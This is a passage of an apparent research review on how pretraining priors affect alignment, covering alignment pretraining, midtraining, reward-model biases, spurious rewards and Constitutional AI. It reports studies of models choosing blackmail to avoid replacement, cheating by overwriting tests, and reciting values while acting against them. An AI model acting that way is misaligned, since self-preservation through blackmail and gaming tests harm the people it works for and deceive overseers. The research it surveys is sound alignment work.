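Later work has extended this method instead of repeating the experiment. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) combined tags on harmful text with filtering, rewritten web pages and examples of refusals. The attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but this result doesn't show how much the tags contributed. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) replaced the two markers with 844 features describing the upcoming text and fed them to a 3-billion-parameter model through a separate channel. The model resisted adversarial prompts that defeated prompt-based control of comparable models.

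Removing all bad text can be counterproductive. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that a model pretrained on 10% toxic data was easier to make non-toxic afterwards than one pretrained on clean data, although it was more toxic before any correction. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that a model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. One plausible explanation is that a model needs a clear internal feature for toxicity before later training can suppress toxicity. If so, changing the pretraining text can affect which features a model learns as well as its preferences.

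### Text about AI systems

Pretraining data includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on deceptive models. A language model prompted with "You are an AI assistant" may predict what an AI assistant would do partly from this writing. This raises the worry, known as self-fulfilling misalignment, that text about badly behaved AI makes real models behave badly.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens. Midtraining is an extra stage of training on selected documents, between pretraining and alignment training. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on that text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI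 systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered situations like theirs. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

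| Base model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect. The drop from 45% to 9% on the article questions could partly come from the model having seen the answers, since roughly 2,800 documents covered situations similar to each question. The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence that the effect generalizes, although the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

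The table gives weaker support to the worry about misaligned AI. With two options in balanced order, random guessing would give 50%, so the increase in misaligned choices from 45% to 51% may mean only that the model preferred the aligned answer less. The increase disappeared on the textbook questions. However, removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, which suggests that the ordinary text had some harmful influence.

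Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. They fine-tuned each model on 2.15 million conversations, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no separate reward model. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on text that included aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text.

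After identical post-training, the model pretrained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. This resembles the toxicity result. It is also a problem for the simple view that models imitate whatever AI systems they read about, because on that view alone, documents about bad behaviour should have made the model worse.

These were single training runs of fairly small models, and choosing between two written options is a limited test of behaviour. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on examples of a narrow kind of bad behaviour causes broader bad behaviour.

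### Why OpenAI found a smaller effect

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on documents about aligned AI, another on documents about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training.

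On the original two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In most chat tests, the two models trained on extra documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained without them. On agentic tests, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether a model will cheat, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

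| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Throughout pretraining and midtraining, with some late-only runs | Only between pretraining and post-training |
| Dose | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million in the late-only runs | About 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Conversations and DPO, including safety examples | Supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training |
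| Evaluation | Two-choice questions | The same questions, plus chat and agentic tests, with reasoning before each answer |

The late stage alone is unlikely to explain the difference. When Tice and colleagues added documents about aligned AI only in the final 1% of base-model training, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout. The late-only runs used a dose not much larger than OpenAI's. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a single pass through 219 million tokens of safety text near the end of pretraining had most of the effect on refusals after DPO that a 500-million-token version had. A larger model might still need a larger dose, and OpenAI lists too small a dose as a possible cause.

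Most of the apparent disagreement probably comes from differences in the evaluations. Where both teams used the same questions, they found effects in the same direction. The null result came from tests that Tice and colleagues did not run, on models too weak to do most of them. A document in which an AI decides to report a software flaw closely resembles a question about that decision, but has little in common with a long coding task in which cheating is one step among many.

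Later training could also have reduced the effect. Scores on nearly all of OpenAI's chat tests improved as reinforcement learning continued, whichever documents the model had seen. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so safety training could not build on them.

Results from Anthropic suggest that the interaction between pretrained priors and alignment methods matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid replacement, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour, and alignment continued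 to improve.

Midtraining can therefore affect agentic behaviour, at least in this test. But Anthropic's experiment differed from OpenAI's in too many ways to identify why the results differed. Anthropic's documents described the values of a particular named assistant, while OpenAI's described invented AI systems. Anthropic's later reinforcement learning also rewarded good behaviour directly. In a related test, Kutasov and colleagues found much more misaligned behaviour when the prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a name other than Claude. This suggests that a model may learn good values for one character without applying them to every AI role.

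### Early or late in pretraining

Late training is much cheaper to repeat, so developers want to know whether they lose anything by waiting. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding short first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token dataset. Each reflection was an assessment of the document against a written constitution. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, while another was trained on the same reflections only at the end. Both then had the same post-training.

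Adding reflections early improved the model's choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, but adding them late did not. In the dilemmas, the model with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the one with late reflections still favoured learning and creativity, as ordinary models did. However, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

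On risky dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the 3-billion-parameter one. The comparison covers only two sizes, and the larger model was also trained on five times as much text, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in current frontier models. The advantage also shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the character in the reflections.

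Sam and colleagues found no single best time to start adding safety data when pretraining 1.7-billion-parameter models. They introduced rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. Under ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% usually gave the safest model. Starting immediately worked best with a search method that discarded continuations likely to lead to a harmful-content tag. A linear probe also separated safe and harmful text more cleanly in models that received the safety data early. Models that received it from the start also saw the most of it, so part of the benefit may come from quantity rather than timing.

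The effect of timing seems to depend on what developers want to change. Late training works well for changing refusals and answers close to the added text, while starting early may help change broader priorities. But an early start can't be necessary for every broad effect, because documents Anthropic added late in training also reduced blackmail.

### The same examples with different reasons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) applies the logic of the grammar experiment to values. The researchers midtrained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, an open base model, each on a different set of documents explaining why the model preferred certain cheeses. One set appealed to affordability and the other to American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which included stated preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

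The first copy later preferred affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the earlier documents must have caused the difference. This is strong evidence that training before fine-tuning can determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples. It doesn't show that ordinary human text favours the interpretation developers want, because the documents here explicitly stated the intended reasons.

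The method also reduced agentic misalignment. Training Qwen2.5-32B, another open model, on documents explaining a set of principles and then fine-tuning it on simple conversations cut its rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5%. Neither stage alone came close to this. However, Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents when it was fine-tuned on enough examples that included written reasoning.

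Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when the later examples are slightly wrong. Their models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. One model trained on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules for choosing crews, and another trained on documents about maximizing profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

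Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit cut the first model's rate of following the charter from 90% to 13%. The reverse change cut the second model's rate of choosing profit from 92% to 46%.

A prior should have most influence when two rules fit the data equally well. In the altered data for the first model, profit explained every example and the charter explained only 98%, so the switch to profit was a reasonable inference. It is still a practical problem, because real preference data contain errors, and systematic errors can favour one wrong rule. If 2% of the labels on medical answers rewarded confident falsehoods over honest doubt, a model might lose the preference for honesty it learned in midtraining.

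The midtrained knowledge also transferred only partly to rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. When all the examples followed the charter but left out two of its seven clauses, midtraining raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. These experiments mostly used one training run per condition. The charter was also invented, so it lacks the support that ordinary pretraining text gives to familiar human values.

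After the charter-trained model learned to choose profit, it still recited the charter and said it preferred rules to profit about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but then chose the profitable crew. Bensinger's objection fits these cases well, though Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had ignored some of the rules or failed to recall them.

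Kutasov and colleagues found that knowledge and behaviour usually improved together. Models that recalled Claude's constitution more accurately were also less likely to blackmail. Some of this correlation may come from the amount of document training, which varied between models and could have improved both. The finding is still compatible with that of Baines and colleagues, because the later training differed. Kutasov and colleagues followed the documents with general chat training that did not contradict them, while Baines and colleagues kept the documents fixed and added examples that contradicted them. Understanding a value seems to make a model more likely to adopt it when later training doesn't contradict it, but a small amount of contrary training can produce a model that understands the value without adopting it.

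## The same alignment training on different pretrained models

Few developers can change a model's pretraining text. Most start with an existing pretrained model, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, and apply similar alignment methods to it. Researchers can therefore study the effect of priors by applying the same alignment training to different pretrained models. This test is less controlled than editing the pretraining text, because models from different companies also differ in size, architecture and vocabulary, but it measures priors that developers encounter in practice.

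### Reward models that favour love or freedom

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma. They used exhaustive token search, which finds a reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring tokens by scoring every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work with this method, a Gemma reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

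To measure this more broadly, they used 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties with other people. The researchers ranked these words by reward on 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

On the positive prompts, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. This matters because a reward model that simply gave familiar words high scores would favour the same words on both kinds of prompt. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

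Llama reward models lean toward agency words only in comparison with Gemma reward models. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The results from a second word list, which covered five moral themes, were harder to interpret. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the model family that ranked the related words higher as answers to "the greatest thing" also ranked them higher as answers to "the worst thing". These differences may have more to do with the words themselves than with the models' values.

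The underlying language models showed the same lean. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models gave to 82 of the nouns, and found the agency and communion pattern in both the instruction-tuned and base versions, so it was present before any alignment training.

They also searched for differences without a word list. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is the starting model reweighted by reward, so the log ratio between two models' probabilities can serve as the reward that would turn one into the other. Raw log ratios are largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted them by the average probability:

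$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p),$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. If Llama gives a word a probability of 0.40 and Gemma gives it 0.05, the score is 0.47. A token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion has a larger log ratio, but its score is almost zero.

For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 shared tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. These results are based on only one question.

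### How much preference data closes the gap

Published reward models differ in their training as well as in their base models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant.

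With a different dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and at least about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to bring the Llama and Gemma reward models close together. More pairs also meant more training steps, but steps alone probably don't explain the improvement, since the gap in the 77,000-pair run stopped shrinking long before training ended.

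There were two exceptions. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and after 100,000 pairs they still differed from both other families. A large gap also remained between the Llama and Gemma versions of another group's reward model, which were trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That design keeps the base model's word-prediction layer and adds a regularizer to preserve its ability to generate text. This may also preserve the base model's leanings, but Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

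These results fit the second mechanism, knowledge of human norms. Preference datasets mostly compare whole answers to practical requests, and few of those comparisons bear on whether love matters more than freedom. Where the labels don't determine how to score an answer, the reward model's scores depend on its base model. The labels must have contained some relevant information, however, because adding more of them moved the two families closer together.

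If a policy and its reward model come from the same model family, the KL penalty and the reward may favour the same values. Suppose a policy starts out twice as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and the reward model scores "freedom" 0.1 higher. With a KL coefficient (β) of 0.25, the optimal policy is about three times as likely to answer "freedom" as "love".

This is a prediction for whole policies, because the experiments tested only reward models. Rankings of single words may also be weak evidence of how a reward model judges a page of medical advice, though Christian and colleagues report that earlier searches over answers of up to nine tokens found similar patterns. All their own training runs used models with 2 or 3 billion parameters and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Training every weight might remove more of the difference.

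### Coin flips that improve one model and not another

The best-known comparison of policies from different model families comes from mathematics. Developers often train models on mathematics problems with a program that checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this check with worse and worse ones. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialized for mathematics, started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

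| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

The same random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when the reward depended on the correct answer.

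It is tempting to think that coin flips help because most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct. The algorithm, GRPO, rules this out. It samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Answers that lose the coin flip get a negative advantage. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the unrewarded ones are too, and the average advantage of a correct answer is zero.

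### Useful habits

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code, which appeared in 65% of its answers. The model could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its accuracy was 61% with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Averaged across the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from words to code.

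They tested the habit of writing code directly by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15 points but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without, so strengthening a common habit helps only if the habit leads to correct answers.

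Code does not fully explain the improvement. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved as much on MATH-500 as it did without that condition, though it improved less on harder tests.

In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the way coin-flip rewards strengthen a habit to clipping, a rule that limits how far training moves a token's probability before the model samples new answers. With the usual setting, a reward stops pushing the probability up once it exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and a penalty stops pushing it down once it falls below 0.8 times that value. Outside this range, the remaining updates all push the probability back towards the range.

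*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this favours likely tokens. For a token that starts at a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect, and it pushes the probability up. A token that starts at 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so their effects tend to balance.

The experiments on clipping had conflicting results. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain from random rewards after they turned clipping off. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that the same model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. They also calculated that, under realistic settings, the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction.

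That calculation is weaker evidence than the experiments because it compares sizes and ignores direction. With coin-flip rewards, the ordinary signal is mostly noise that cancels over many updates, while a small push in a constant direction accumulates. Runs without clipping also varied widely with the random seed, which could explain why the two groups reached opposite results.

### Memorized answers

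Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had been trained on the MATH-500 test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from this partial text. It completed none of the problems word for word in a set released in 2025, after the model.

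They then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes, that could not have appeared in any training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern on AIME 2025, a competition held after their models' training data ended. Rewards not based on the correct answer changed accuracy there by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

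The evidence that Qwen memorized parts of MATH-500 is strong, but it is less clear that memory explains the gain from random rewards. Besides being new, the new problems differ from competition problems in requiring long decimal calculations. A habit such as writing code may help less when the model has to predict the result of a ten-step calculation. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's base models scored much better without the standard chat formatting, so some of the improvement on MATH-500 probably came from adapting to an unfamiliar format.

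*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates layers inside Qwen that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall during this training. But it counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right after, which partly assumes the conclusion.

### A strong start and narrow prompts

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. One of their examples is a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. With random rewards and no clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although it may also have been trained on the test questions.

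The Llama result shows that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out memorization. Chen and colleagues note signs that both the original Llama and its teacher were exposed to MATH-500 in training.

Their mathematical account explains stability better than improvement. Suppose $c$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct. Before scaling, a correct reward would give these answers a total advantage of $c(G-c)/G$. Coin-flip rewards lose all of this advantage on average, and the variance of the loss is $c(G-c)/(4G)$. In a group of 16, the variance is 1 when eight answers are correct and 0.44 when 14 are correct, so a strong model's training fluctuates less. But correct answers still have no advantage on average.

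Clay and colleagues suggest that the gains from random rewards depend on the training prompts. They reproduced the gains by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems. Training it the same way on 10,000 varied user requests produced little improvement on one mathematics benchmark and lowered accuracy on another.

Training a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 86% to about 32%, but barely changed its general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. With random rewards on the broad set, all three collapsed. Clay and colleagues conclude that narrow training makes a model more likely to do what it already tends to do on those prompts, which helps only if that behavior is usually right. The narrow set was a hundred times smaller than the broad one, so the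 model saw each prompt far more often, and this repetition may matter as much as the narrow subject.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes the cause of these gains as still contested. Part of the problem is a lack of variety in the models studied, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### Two checkpoints, the same answers and the same rewards

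In all these comparisons, each model trained on its own answers. A better model may improve more because it produces better answers to learn from, or because it learns differently from the same answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *Probe with Participation Trophies*.

They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Each checkpoint wrote a fixed set of answers to newly generated arithmetic problems. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, with the same random rewards and the same initial values for the added weights. They ran each combination 16 times.

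| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Early midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

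The midtrained checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. Memorized test questions can't explain this because the problems were new, and the quality of the sampled answers can't either, because both learners had the same ones. One run reached 80% using random rewards and answers from a checkpoint that was right 2.5% of the time, but most runs gained far less.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens and trained a later midtraining checkpoint with random rewards. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% when they removed it. There was no problem to solve in either case, so training probably strengthened a general way the model had already learned to respond to mathematics prompts.

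This supports the explanation based on habits, but the habit need not be code. The effect is also unreliable. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. Shao and colleagues found no such gain for OLMo2-7B, but they used a different test and the results vary widely, so the two findings are compatible.

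Correct rewards worked much earlier in pretraining than random rewards did. At 34 billion tokens, neither kind of reward helped. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3 points. Starting accuracy predicted these gains poorly. Two checkpoints that began at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Starting accuracy therefore doesn't capture everything that pretraining contributes to later learning.

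### Raising and lowering a behaviour before training

In their film quotation experiment, Clay and colleagues changed the models' starting behaviour directly. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the quotation more often and another to avoid it, then trained both using reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward.

| Model | Rate before reinforcement learning | Rate afterwards |
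|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, raised | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, raised | 8.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, raised | 42.8% | 100.0% |

All the copies trained to avoid the quotation stayed at zero. Model size explains little of this pattern, because the largest model failed when it started at zero and the smallest succeeded once its starting rate was 8%.

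In groups of eight sampled answers, a model that produces the quotation in 3.5% of its answers will produce it at least once in about a quarter of groups. At a rate of 0.5%, this falls to about 4% of groups.

There is no universal threshold, however. In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved one competition problem 3.9% of the time, slightly above the starting success rate from which Qwen2-7B learned the quotation. Training with an all-or-nothing reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate only to 10.2%.

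Partial credit changed this result. Clay and colleagues had a larger language model check each solution for five steps, such as finding the right relationship between the two unknowns. Later steps earned more, and all five together earned 0.6, while only the correct answer earned 1. The model trained with this reward solved the problem 92.2% of the time. Some of its solutions combined partial steps into valid arguments that differed from the one used to train the raised copy.

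For the quotation, partial credit depended on how many single-character edits would turn the model's text into the target. Training with this partial credit raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0.5% to 48.8%. It raised Qwen2-1.5B much less, from 0.3% to 7.0%, and models that started at zero stayed at zero.

Dense reward thus taught rare behaviour, but in these tests it never produced behaviour missing from the initial samples. The copy trained to avoid the correct answer to the competition problem came closest. It relearned the steps, and its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a solution could earn without the correct answer, but it never gave that answer.

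### When starting behaviour limits training

A model's starting behaviour matters most when the reward is all or nothing and the wanted behaviour is too rare to appear in the samples. It matters much less when the reward rises with intermediate steps that the model sometimes takes. Better sampling, a few demonstrations or a more detailed reward can each remove the limit set by starting behaviour, as an earlier supervised phase did in the work of Razin and colleagues. The checkpoint experiments also show that two models that succeed equally often can still learn at very different rates.

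The same limit applies to behaviour that developers don't want. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues with a deliberately faulty checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Training with this checker cut a model's real accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Across several such faults, the damage depended on how often the model already produced the fault's trigger, multiplied by how much the trigger improved its reward. The same product of probability and advantage drives policy gradient updates.

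They also review work by Khalifa and colleagues, who trained models on programming tasks where a model could cheat by overwriting the tests. Six of the models had first been fine-tuned on a set of examples, 1.2% of which showed this cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. Lack of coverage may therefore delay cheating in a pretrained model that rarely cheats, just as it stops another model from learning a quotation.

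Cheating on tests is the closest any of these policy experiments comes to alignment. The rest measure skills, namely solving a problem, writing code or reproducing a sentence. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, for example, so researchers could give every model the same reward and attribute differences in the results to the policy. Rewards for honesty or kindness usually come from another pretrained model, and Christian and colleagues found that training two such models on identical labels does not make them reward the same things. A developer who makes honest answers common in the starting policy therefore still needs a reward model that scores them above dishonest ones.

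## Methods that work through language: critique, principles and instructions

One way to get a reward model that prefers honest answers is to write that preference as a rule and have a language model apply it. This relies on the language model's understanding of instructions.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote a separate set of 16 principles for each of the two training stages.

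The first stage begins with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The model was then given a pre-written request to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. Its critique was that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. After a second request to remove the harmful content, the model rewrote its answer to advise strongly against hacking and warn of legal trouble.

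Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers. The training examples left out the critiques and principles, so the model had to learn to give the better answer from the prompt alone.

In the second stage, a language model replaces the human judges. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. Another pretrained model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, one principle and both answers, marked (A) and (B). Under one principle, the better answer is the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" serve as the label.

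Suppose these probabilities are 0.24 and 0.06, with the rest on other tokens. Dividing by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. The reward model then trains on the target $q=0.8$ with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-q\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of A minus the score of B. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=q$, which means a difference of ln 4, or about 1.39. A hard label of 1 would keep pushing the scores apart without limit, and Bai and colleagues found that the graded labels worked much better. When they had the feedback model reason in writing first, it became almost certain of one option, so they restricted $q$ to between 0.4 and 0.6.

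The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary RLHF. The reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so the feedback model replaced human labels only for harm.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human labels for harm. Part of this advantage may come from a change in the workers' instructions. Those who supplied the earlier harm labels often rewarded evasive answers, whereas those in the final test were told to prefer answers in which the model explained its objections. Training for too long made the model add stock phrases, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

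Constitutional AI also draws on other mechanisms. The principles never define "harmful", so the feedback model has to apply what it learned about human norms in pretraining. The first stage is partly meant to improve the model's initial behaviour, so that it produces good answers to reward sooner during reinforcement learning. The results show that the whole procedure works on a capable pretrained model, but they don't measure how much the model's ability to understand instructions contributes.

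### What a network without pretraining would need first

To follow a request to remove harmful content, a network with random weights would first have to learn to connect the words to features of its own output and to change those features. It would also have to do this for criticisms that never appeared with a correction in its training data.

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained an agent from scratch on the easiest part of this problem. The agent moved coloured blocks around a small grid, which it saw as an image. Its instructions came from a formal grammar with 990 possible expressions, such as one meaning "put a red circle directly above a blue square".

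The reward model learned from pairs of an instruction and a grid that satisfied it. Its negative examples were grids the agent had produced while trying to follow an instruction. This became a problem as the agent improved, because more of its grids were correct but still counted as failures. Bahdanau and colleagues got the best results by discarding the 75% of the agent's grids that the reward model rated highest and using only the rest as negative examples.

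The agent eventually succeeded 99.5% of the time. It reached 60% with 8,000 example pairs, or about eight per instruction, and the best results took more than 100,000 pairs. In most experiments, the researchers also helped by building the network to mirror the grammatical structure of each instruction, so the agent didn't have to learn how the words fitted together.

All this taught the agent a few colours, shapes and spatial relations. Teaching a network in the same way to act on the criticism "this advice sounds more certain than the evidence allows" would take many examples of advice that was overconfident and advice that wasn't. Someone would have to label the examples for overconfidence, which is the property the written criticism was supposed to convey. Ordinary text already contains many examples of people criticizing and correcting each other's work, so pretraining can supply much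 of the knowledge needed to act on criticism before alignment training starts.

### Early studies across model sizes

Three studies from 2022 and 2023 examined how models' ability to use written requests changed with size. The models are now old, so the sizes at which they succeeded are mainly of historical interest.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, gave models sentences containing up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three specific ones. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly. OpenAI had not disclosed the models' sizes, so the sizes below are estimates.

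| | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

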